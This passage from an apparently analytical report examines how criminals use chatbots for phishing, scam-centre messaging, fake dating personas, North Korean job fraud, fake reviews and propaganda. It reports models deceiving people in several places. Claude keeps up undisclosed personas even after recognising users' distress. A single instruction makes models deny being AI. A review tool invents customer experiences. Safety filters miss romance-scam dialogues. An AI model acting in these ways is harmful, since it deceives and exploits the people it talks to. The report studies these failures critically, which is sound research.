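| Generic, by a model, to staff with public information | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person, to staff with public information | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by a model, to staff without public information | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by a person, to staff without public information | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

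Czybik and colleagues put the models' click rate at 10.0% of emails sent and say that tailoring almost tripled the click rate. But most of the people who got a generic email had no public information online, while everyone who got a tailored one did. Among staff with public information, the two generic emails had a combined click rate of 5.9%. The tailored emails did about 1.8 times as well, which is still a clear effect but much smaller than the reported near-tripling.

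The human writer did more than twice as well as the models. The earlier trial found a tie, but the larger study is better evidence because its human writer also tailored each email. However, its models were small, and the researchers expect stronger ones to do better. More information did not help the models. Their click rate was 12.7% with the people they had the least information about and 6.3% with those they had the most information about.

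Even so, a criminal might prefer the models. The 100 handwritten emails took nearly 12 hours and brought 24 clicks. The automated process cost about $120, or three cents an email, and brought 330 clicks. An attacker would still do better to write by hand when targeting one particular executive, but doesn't need to when any password from a large organisation will do.

Other researchers have measured people's opinions of phishing emails instead of whether they click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious they found AI-written and real phishing emails, because deceiving the intended targets would have raised ethical concerns. Such ratings are weaker evidence than people's behavior in a busy inbox.

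### From a click to a loss

In all of the click trials, anyone who followed a link counted as deceived. A criminal usually needs more than a click, such as a password typed into a fake page, and a way to use it. Heiding and Lermen call the volunteers who clicked "compromised", which overstates what they measured. One of those volunteers, an 85-year-old retired physician, had earlier given his card details to a real phisher, but his bank blocked the charge. A second login check, such as a code on the user's phone, can also make a stolen password useless.

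Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate the return. The expected revenue from one email is

p × q × m,

where p is the chance of a click, q the chance that a click leads to money, and m the amount gained. They took p from their trial and set m at $136, an industry estimate. For q they found no credible figure for phishing, so they borrowed rates from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. With p at 54%, an email earns about 44 cents at the lowest rate and $5.80 at the highest. For an American who could be earning an average wage instead, automated phishing goes from a loss of $11 an hour to a profit of $310. The paper's headline, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, rests on this borrowed number and leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

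The click rates may be too high or too low. The people in the 101-person trial had told the researchers their field of study and were expecting targeted marketing emails, so an email about their research would not have seemed strange. But only 60 of them showed any sign of activity, and some of the rest may never have opened the email. The older volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful, but the reporters had picked the most persuasive emails. Staff at the German university had received a warning and training material a week before the first emails went out.

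The trials also partly removed the obstacle of spam filters. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their server from filtering, and Heiding and colleagues reworded their spam email until it got through, so it differed somewhat from the spam that criminals send. But the exemption may not have mattered much. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one out of 3,949. They note that a filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names, which better wording does not hide.

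The pretext of a phishing email can matter as much as who wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of simulated phishing, describes an experiment on 7,225 students in which 13.3% clicked on average, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration. Comparing click rates from different trials is therefore a poor way to judge whether a person or a model wrote the more convincing text.

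### Phishing outside the trials

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to look for AI-written text in real malicious email. They estimate that by April 2025 models had written at least 51% of the spam in their data and 14% of the business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies. This agrees with what OpenAI saw in "Phish and Scripts". Barracuda, which supplied the data, sells email protection, but academics led the analysis. Much spam is unwanted advertising, so the 51% is not an estimate for phishing.

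We cannot tell from the use of AI how many people it deceived, and police figures help only a little. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime that year, with phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) among the most frequent. Yet phishing is not among the FBI's ten costliest types, the tenth of which cost $282 million. Business email compromise is second, at $3 billion. A phishing email is often only the first step in another crime, so some of the losses it causes may be counted under that crime.

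The FBI also counted complaints involving AI for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's examples are fake profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents, and investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI says the count may be too low. Phishing emails are an obvious gap because a well-written email gives no sign of whether a chatbot wrote it, whereas a victim who hears a cloned voice may later realise that it was fake.

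## Scam scripts, invented identities and translation

Many scams depend on a long conversation. The scammer poses as a lover, an investment adviser or a lawyer, sometimes for months and often in a language they do not speak. Most of the messages in such a conversation are ordinary, so a chatbot has little reason to refuse to write them.

### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, a threat report from February 2026, divides a scam into three stages. The ping is the first contact, such as a text message, an advert or a reply to a social media post. The zing makes the target easier to manipulate by stirring an emotion such as attraction, excitement about a deal or alarm about an unpaid bill. In the sting, the scammer takes the money. One message can combine the first two stages, as when a stranger's text offers a high salary for almost no work.

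Swindlers were already running scams by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century. Chatbots can write the text for all three stages of a scam, but text alone is not enough to carry one out.

| Stage | What chatbots supplied | What the scammers still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ping | Adverts, cold text messages, comments on strangers' posts | Accounts, phone numbers and money for adverts |
| Zing | Translated replies, romantic messages, life stories for invented people | Staff or software to keep the conversation going, and a face for video calls |
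| Sting | Payment demands, excuses for new fees, fake documents | A convincing fake platform, and accounts to receive and launder the money |

OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a group that wrote short job offers in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The offers were part of a task scam, in which victims do trivial online jobs and must then pay to withdraw their supposed earnings. Few criminal groups could have written in all six languages without help. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a different group, which wrote short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. The group often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf.

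### Translation and office work

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that most of scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were basic tasks such as translation. All the scam operations it had banned that year used the chatbot mainly to run existing schemes faster and at a larger scale. One group wrote an entire WhatsApp group chat in Chinese, then had ChatGPT translate it in a single block. The chat had half a dozen accounts, one posing as an "investment expert" and the others as investors of varying confidence and experience. A newcomer would have seen what looked like a lively discussion among strangers.

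*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The researchers interviewed 145 scam-centre insiders, most of them trafficking survivors forced to work there. From late 2024 they asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all 34 said their operation used ChatGPT every day. Workers routinely had it polish rough drafts, translate messages and draft replies from a victim's chat history. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

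The researchers found interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the 34 people interviewed are not a random sample of scam workers. But the interviews and OpenAI's investigations are separate evidence, and in both, translation and routine messages were the main uses of chatbots.

Fluent translation gives scammers a much wider choice of victims. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, described his work to the Associated Press for *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026). He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks. Records he smuggled out list about 50,000 people targeted in a single month, not all of whom necessarily lost money. They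 were in at least 17 countries and included a tailor in Kurdistan and a dairy farmer in Georgia. No one person could have written to all of them in their own languages. Koorimannil's software ran on American companies' AI models.

Scam centres also have routine office work. OpenAI found a centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft staff announcements, assign desks and dormitory beds, and manage its accounts. Some of its operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. Drafting an office rota is as ordinary a task as translating a greeting, but requests like these can reveal more about the user than a request for a love letter does.

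### "Date Bait"

A scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait" targeted young Indonesian men and very likely originated in Cambodia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one customer who had connected its models to the scammers' own software.

The scammers had ChatGPT write adverts for "Klub Romantis", a supposed high-end dating and escort service. They paid to show the adverts on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who followed the link reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered them a choice of women and types of relationship and then directed them to the messaging app Telegram.

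There, automated software and human staff using ChatGPT continued the conversation in increasingly romantic and sexual language. The receptionist character invited the target to join a dating platform, where a feed displayed congratulations to invented customers for completing "missions" and winning prizes. A "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete missions of his own. Each mission required a larger payment, such as a hotel deposit or a fee for a "VIP card".

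The scammers called the last payment the "kill". They invented a final fee, collected as much as the victim could pay and then blocked him. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI gives this as $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is about $1,200, so one of the two figures seems to be off by a factor of ten.

ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and produced daily reports listing each target with an estimated "kill" value. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

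An advert for a dating club gives no sign of a crime, but a report that estimates how much to take from each victim is much harder to mistake for honest business, although jargon may have disguised its meaning. OpenAI mentions neither refusals nor jailbreaks in this case, so ChatGPT apparently produced both the advert and the report when asked. "Date Bait" is therefore only partly a case of harmless-looking requests, because the purpose of the reports was visible and the safeguards did not block them.

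### "False Witness"

The scammers in "False Witness" targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. They offered to recover the losses, posing as at least six invented law firms, as real lawyers and as the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI unit where Americans report online fraud. This operation, too, very likely came from Cambodia.

According to OpenAI, the ping was again social media posts and adverts, some of them written with ChatGPT. For the zing, the "lawyers" used messages drafted with the chatbot to reassure victims that they worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and would charge nothing until the client had all the money back. They then asked for a deposit to activate an account, a consultation fee or a 15% "service fee", payable in cryptocurrency before the victim received anything.

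Translation was again the most common request. The scammers pasted messages to and from their targets and asked for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. A real law firm with foreign clients might make the same requests.

Some accounts had OpenAI's models create lawyers' registration records, a membership card for the New York State Bar Association, and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. A confidentiality agreement is a standard legal document, but a private user has few honest reasons to generate a bar association's membership card. The model could have identified that request as suspicious without any information about the victims.

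### The Poipet network

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a larger mix of schemes. Following a lead from WhatsApp, the company had banned a network of accounts that was probably operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The users ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and posed as police officers collecting fines for serious crimes. They switched between these stories or combined them, for example by using a dating profile to introduce an investment in gold.

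ChatGPT translated and wrote the conversations. The users also generated images of forged passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and trading screens. As in "False Witness", the conversations could often pass as ordinary messages, but the forgeries were more revealing.

Users in this case created adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. They also kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but it considered the material consistent with reports of criminal groups that lure workers with job offers and hold them through debt. A person who asks for a translated love letter may therefore be a victim too, and banning that person's account does not stop the people who run the compound.

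### The dating-app network

People did much of the chatting in the Cambodian scams, but a company in China handed most of its own chatting to Claude. Anthropic found that the company, an app studio, had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them largely with AI personas, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person.

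Users in the United States swiped through profiles, about three-quarters of which were Claude personas. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which users could refill by buying in-app coins. The software also generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whose presence made the whole app more believable. The studio recruited them as gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, and paid them by the message, call or follow. Even these workers did not have to write much, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

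According to Anthropic, the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, in which people knowingly chat with invented characters. The personas were never to disclose that they were automated, and they were to deflect requests for photos and video calls. But an honest role-play app may also want its characters to stay in character. The difference is whether the customer knows the character is automated. Claude could not see the advertising that promised human company, and no single conversation showed how the studio made its money.

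Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, it recognised the harm in its written reasoning, including after users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but continued as the persona. Missing context cannot excuse those replies. Uppaal and colleagues saw similar behaviour in tests, where models could often identify a risk they had just failed to act on.

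The network also suggests that automation has advanced since the interviews with scam workers. Gressel and colleagues had heard of no operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. One reason was that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. The dating studio came close to full automation, but its scheme was simpler because it made its money from in-app purchases and didn't need a skilled scammer to persuade people to invest their savings.

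### North Korean job fraud

In most of these scams, the chatbot helps trick someone into paying for nothing. North Korea's remote workers also deceive the people who pay them, but they do some work in return. They take programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and their wages help fund the state.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts whose activity matched this scheme. The users had ChatGPT write CVs and cover letters for invented applicants and suggest answers to interview questions. After apparently being hired, they used it to write code and messages to colleagues. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls or worked at strange hours.

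In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some of the North Korean workers it investigated seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. North Korea had previously needed years to train such workers. They relied on Claude for skills they lacked, whereas the scam centres OpenAI described had mostly gained speed and scale.

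The fraud lies in the false identity, the sanctions breach and the access to the company's systems, not in the code. Better answers from the chatbot do not reduce the harm, because competent work keeps the impostor employed. Of the requests OpenAI described, only those for cover stories point clearly to deception.

Fraud statistics measure this harm poorly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from employment scams involving AI at almost $13 million. It describes applicants who use false voices in online interviews, without singling out North Koreans, and says they generally seem to want access to private networks, not money. An employer who paid a salary and received working code may not report a loss.

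### A trial of AI friendship

Threat reports cannot show whether a chatbot makes a scam more persuasive, since nobody runs the same scam without one for comparison. Gressel and colleagues tested part of the question in an experiment. They told volunteers that they would spend a week getting to know two people over WhatsApp, but one of the two was a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages and imitated the way people text.

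Both partners followed a plan adapted from scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic. The volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform of a real scam.

Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app the AI recommended, and 18% installed the one the human recommended. They also gave the AI higher scores on questionnaires about trust, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. One said after the study, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That volunteer had briefly suspected it was an AI but accepted its denial.

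The percentages for the app represent 10 people who complied with the model and 4 who complied with the human. Because every volunteer dealt with both partners, that difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance only if everyone who complied with the human had also complied with the model. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool. The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work, so they were probably less skilled than practised scammers, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. Installing a free app is also a far smaller step than handing over savings. The trial is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could sustain a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it would take more money than a professional scammer.

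Developers train models to disclose that they are AI, but a single sentence in the program's instructions was enough to make it lie about being human. In a separate test, the researchers asked three models whether they were human, using five versions of the question 20 times each, and none disclosed that it was AI. The one-sentence instruction could be called a jailbreak because it defeated a trained safeguard, but the maker of a role-play game would write the same sort of sentence.

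Content filters were no better at spotting the deception. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, which ended before anyone took any money. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which made threatening demands, but only 2% of the romance dialogues, which read as friendly chat. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of the romance dialogues, all for irrelevant reasons; in one case it flagged affectionate teasing as harassment. That tool looks mainly for abusive language and missed the tax scams as well.

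### What victims lost

Most of what OpenAI knows about the damage comes from the scammers' own messages. The "Date Bait" messages suggested that the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. In "False Witness" and the Poipet case, the scammers mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands. OpenAI could not verify any of this. Scam workers often face punishment for missing quotas, so they have reason to exaggerate to their supervisors. Anthropic gives no figure for what users of the dating network spent.

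Even accurate totals would not show how much of the money the chatbot brought in. OpenAI considers targeted adverts a key reason people engaged with "Date Bait", and it expects the way an operation reaches people to matter however much AI it uses. Official data also suggest that distribution is important. Americans reported losing more money in 2025 to scams that began on social media than to those that began any other way, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Human staff matter most at the end of a scam. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that senior specialists took over to extract the money, because a mistake at that stage could waste weeks of work.

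The FBI provides the most detailed official figures. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The table compares all reported losses with those in complaints that mentioned AI.

| Type of crime | All losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
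| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The 2% for romance scams contrasts sharply with the interviews, in which every insider asked about AI said their operation used ChatGPT daily. Both findings can be true, because a well-translated love letter, like a well-written phishing email, gives the victim no sign that a chatbot was used. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. The AI figures also include cloned voices and fake videos, so they do not measure chatbot use specifically. The romance scam category, for example, includes calls that imitate a relative in distress. Much of the damage from romance-baiting probably appears under investment scams, because the victims lose their money to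 fake investments.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, recorded $15.9 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Its estimate for 2024, which allows for unreported losses, ran as high as $195.9 billion. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so its total should not be added to the FBI's. The FTC's total includes $3.5 billion lost to impostor scams, in which criminals pose as somebody the victim trusts, a rise of nearly 20% (FTC, 2026).

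Some scam losses have fallen. In Britain, the banking trade body UK Finance (2026) reported that losses to romance fraud rose by 23% in 2025 to £39.2 million, and losses to investment fraud by 40% to £221.5 million. But losses to criminals posing as banks or the police fell by 12%, even though a chatbot can write a fake message from a bank as easily as one from a romantic partner. Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) reports that scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to partnerships and enforcement, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation.

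Criminals in all these countries had access to better chatbots than a year earlier, so the quality of chatbots alone does not determine how much people lose. Better chatbots could still have increased losses, since Singapore's might have fallen further without them. National totals do not show how much chatbots contributed, because advertising, policing and banks' controls also affect losses.

### Chatbots that identify scams

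People also use chatbots to protect themselves, by pasting in a suspicious message and asking whether it is genuine. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. For every scam operation in that month's report, OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for somebody and suggest safety measures.

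The estimate makes it plausible that many people use ChatGPT to protect themselves from scams, and they would lose that help if a policy made the chatbot avoid the subject entirely. But OpenAI did not explain how it counted, and "up to" means that three to one is the upper limit. People who ask whether a message is a scam are also much easier to count than scammers who ask for a translation. If some scam use looked like ordinary work and went undetected, the true ratio of protective use to scam use would be lower.

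A count of uses also doesn't compare benefit with harm. A single question may protect a pensioner's savings or only confirm a suspicion, and a translated advert may reach nobody or thousands of people. The ratio also implies a lot of abuse. If OpenAI counted both kinds of use in the same way, millions of protective uses a month mean at least half a million uses for scams.

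## Fake reviews

A fake review can deceive buyers with one short post, while a romance scammer has to keep a conversation going for weeks. Fake reviews are also the clearest case of a harm that does not show in the text, as with the plumber's payment reminder. A dog owner who likes a shampoo and its manufacturer can publish the same four sentences, and the manufacturer's version is fraudulent only because the writer never washed a dog with the product.

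### From a product name to thousands of reviews

The best-documented example is Rytr, an American writing service that let subscribers choose from 43 types of text, such as emails, blog posts and story plots. Users didn't need a jailbreak to generate reviews, because Rytr offered them as a feature. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr added a "Testimonial & Review" option in April 2021. Users picked a language, tone and creativity level, entered a name and a title, and asked for up to three versions.

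One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" into Rytr, which generated a review from a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked about a roof inspection by "this roofing company near me" and received a recommendation from a supposed roofer who had been using the company for over two years. A third entered the name of a replica Gucci canvas bag, and the resulting review praised its hard shell, although the bag was canvas.

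Missing context does not fully excuse these answers. An honest customer has an experience to report, but these users entered none, so Rytr made up the shedding and the two years as a loyal customer. It could have asked what happened or left blanks for the user to fill in, without judging anyone's intentions. A dishonest seller could still invent the details, but that would take longer than generating another review.

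Generating the text is the cheap part of a fake review operation. In December 2022, one subscriber to a $29-a-month plan with unlimited output generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, at less than a tenth of a cent per review.

To publish fake reviews, a seller also needs accounts that pass for customers and, on sites that confirm purchases, a record of an order. The reviews must also get past the site's checks, which can cover when reviews are posted and by whom, as well as what they say. In a comment on the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), a retailer described brokers who coordinate the writing, buying and selling of fake reviews in bulk. A chatbot can replace these brokers' writers, but it does not supply the accounts.

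### The case against Rytr

The FTC published its complaint on 25 September 2024, along with a settlement that Rytr had already accepted. The FTC made two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The first was that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people. The second was that the review service was unfair, because it was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

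The FTC's main evidence was the number of reviews that subscribers had generated. It counted 24 subscribers who had generated over 10,000 reviews each, 114 with over 1,000 and 630 with over 100. One had generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving companies. Another had generated hundreds for garage-door repair firms in 13 named cities, from Seattle to Port St. Lucie. A subscriber who had signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business whose name matched the address. The FTC concluded that the service had "no or de minimis" (negligible) legitimate use.

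After a public comment period, the commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The FTC issued the final order on 16 December 2024 and announced it two days later, according to *Rytr*, a timeline by the watchdog Truth in Advertising. In the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The 20-year order banned Rytr from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" a generator of reviews, a feature the company had already withdrawn. Rytr could keep its other tools, so a customer could presumably still have asked a general writing tool for text to use as a review.

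On 22 December 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside. The votes came from Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and had since become chairman, and Mark Meador, who was not a commissioner when the FTC brought the case. *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5, and that an order with no violation behind it unduly burdened AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to look for such orders among its past cases.

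The FTC's 2025 order cites no new evidence about what Rytr's customers did with their reviews and largely adopts the 2024 dissents. It also overstates what the complaint says. According to the order, the complaint acknowledged legitimate uses, including an editable first draft, but the paragraph it cites says only that Rytr produced genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little effort. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) summarises the decision as a finding that the company was not responsible for any fake reviews, but the FTC found only that the complaint had not made out a case. No court ruled on either view, because Rytr settled the original case and consented to the 2025 order.

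### Whether the tool is at fault

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traces the charge of supplying the means to deceive back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible.

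Ferguson accepted that a supplier is liable for a product that is deceptive in itself or has no use except deception. But a customer could use Rytr to draft an honest review, and a law against anything that might help people lie would also cover pencils, printers and word processors. For a product with both honest and deceptive uses, Ferguson would require the government to show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it to deceive. In one older case, a clockmaker was liable because it had licensed its trademark to a firm that it knew was misleading buyers, and did nothing about it.

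Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the benefits that the majority had left out. Many people find reviews tedious to write, and other shoppers benefit if a drafting aid leads people to write more of them. Even a wrong detail could help, because a dog owner who reads in the draft that the shampoo reduced shedding may remember that the shedding got worse and correct the review.

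Both dissenters also pointed out that the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that anybody had posted. This lack of evidence is the weakest part of the case. The agency had Rytr's records but apparently never matched them to reviews on a public site, which would have demonstrated a harm that was otherwise only likely.

The dissents are weakest on the heavy users. Holyoak noted that one request could return three drafts and that the FTC often did not say what period the totals covered. Even counting every three drafts as one review, the 39,200 generated for replica handbags and watches come to about 13,000 reviews in a month, and nobody has honest opinions of that many replicas. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used".

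The volumes also weaken the comparison with pencils. Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr had records of what its customers wrote, and the evidence against those customers came from its files. The central question is whether those records gave the company "reason to know", and the FTC did not argue this properly in 2024. It alleged that the records existed, but not that anyone at Rytr had looked at them or ignored a warning.

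Outside groups were divided in the same way. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2024) supported the FTC and said fake reviews persist because of a lack of consequences, including for platforms that tolerate or facilitate them. The software industry association SIIA objected in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), quoting Holyoak's argument that the harms were speculative.

Based on the evidence in the complaint, some of Rytr's customers were almost certainly preparing to deceive people, but the FTC had not shown that the service had no other use. Banning the feature also treated someone who wanted help with one review the same as the subscriber who generated 83,000. A limit on reviews per account would have hindered that subscriber while hardly affecting someone who needed only one.

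### Who is responsible under US and UK law

The FTC's rule on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024, after the agency had announced its complaint against Rytr. The rule bars businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was like. A business may not buy such reviews of its own products if it knew or should have known that they were false. It also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative.

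The rule does not mention AI. It prohibits people from inventing an experience in a review for a business, even if they write it by hand, but someone can have a chatbot write up a real experience without breaking it.

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since 6 April 2025. It defines a review as fake if it claims to be based on a person's genuine experience but is not, so this law also depends on whether the experience was genuine, not on who or what wrote the review. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The two laws differ most in what they require of websites and of companies that help with fake reviews.

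| Who | US rule | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| A business that writes or orders fake reviews | Liable; for bought reviews, only if it knew or should have known | Liable |
| A broker who sells them | Liable | Liable |
| A website that publishes customers' reviews | Exempt from the bans on buying and procuring if it merely hosts them | Must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes |
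| A company whose service makes faking easier | Left open | Liable if it offers traders a service for faking reviews or facilitating it |
| An ordinary customer who writes an honest review, even for payment | Not liable | Not liable for the review being fake, but the payment must not be hidden |

The American rule might not have applied to Rytr. It defines a consumer review as one that someone has submitted and a website has published, so a draft in a user's account may not count. A trade association asked the FTC to confirm that it has no express power to punish those who merely assist a violation, but the agency declined to address the question. The British ban on facilitation seems to fit review generators better, although a company could still argue that it offered a drafting aid to honest customers.

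In the United States, FTC staff have said that ordinary consumers are not liable for fake reviews, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC FAQs on Consumer Review Testimonials Rule* (2024) notes that the guidance does not explain what happens to a consumer who takes money for one. A person who makes a business of writing fake reviews can be liable.

On the day it dropped the Rytr order, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule. The template, *Warning Letter* (2025), cites civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Its example of misconduct is a company paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, which requires no chatbot. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that in 2026 the federal government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, partly over the truthfulness of its reviews. The FTC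 has kept pursuing fake reviews, but it now targets the businesses that use them rather than the maker of a writing tool.

### How many reviews are AI-written

The Associated Press reported in December 2024 that The Transparency Company had run its software on 73 million American reviews of home, legal and medical services. The company judged nearly 14% likely to be fake and was highly confident that 2.3 million, or about 3% of all the reviews, were partly or wholly AI-generated. Its business is detecting fake reviews, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

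The second figure is very sensitive to detection errors. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, about 700,000 of the 2.3 million flagged reviews would be false alarms. The sample also covers only three kinds of service, so the 3% cannot be extended to products such as shampoo or handbags.

The two percentages measure different things, because a customer with shaky English may ask a chatbot to tidy up a truthful complaint, and a broker may pay people to write fake reviews. Even if every review in the sample that the software attributed to AI were fake, those reviews would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes. By this estimate, people wrote most fake reviews in 2024, unless the software missed a great deal of AI text.

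### Telling them apart

Experiments suggest that readers can barely tell AI-written reviews from real ones. For *Creating and Detecting Fake Reviews of Online Products* (2022), Salminen and colleagues generated reviews with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and mixed them with real ones from Amazon. People sorted them correctly about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier the researchers trained for the task was about 97% accurate, but it was trained and tested on output from the same model, so it might do worse if a seller used a different one.

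In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng and colleagues found that people asked to distinguish real reviews from fakes written by newer models were right 50.8% of the time. The language models they tested on the same task did no better, and some did worse. These were general-purpose models, so the result does not rule out that a specialised classifier could succeed.

Both experiments counted a review as fake if a machine had written it and as real if it came from an existing collection of customers' reviews. They therefore tested whether anybody can recognise AI text. Someone with a perfect score would still miss false reviews written by paid humans, and could wrongly flag honest customers who used AI to help with the wording. Meng and colleagues recommend that sites rely on verified purchases instead. This would check whether the reviewer bought the product, but an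 employee's relative could also buy it and leave a five-star review.

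## Propaganda and the office work behind it

An influence operation passes off its organisers' political opinions as other people's, much as a fake review passes off a seller's praise as a customer's. The organisers need a message, articles and comments that carry it, seemingly independent authors, accounts or websites to publish under, and an audience. A chatbot can write the text, invent the authors and help program the software that runs the accounts. The organisers usually supply the message themselves and have the most trouble finding an audience.

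In a Kenyan campaign that Anthropic described in September 2026, one person chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 tweets. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The person used the same template to advertise shops. Posts promoting a minister or a brand could be honest publicity if they appear under the sender's own name, but this person told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, so part of the deception was visible in the request.

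### The Breakout Scale

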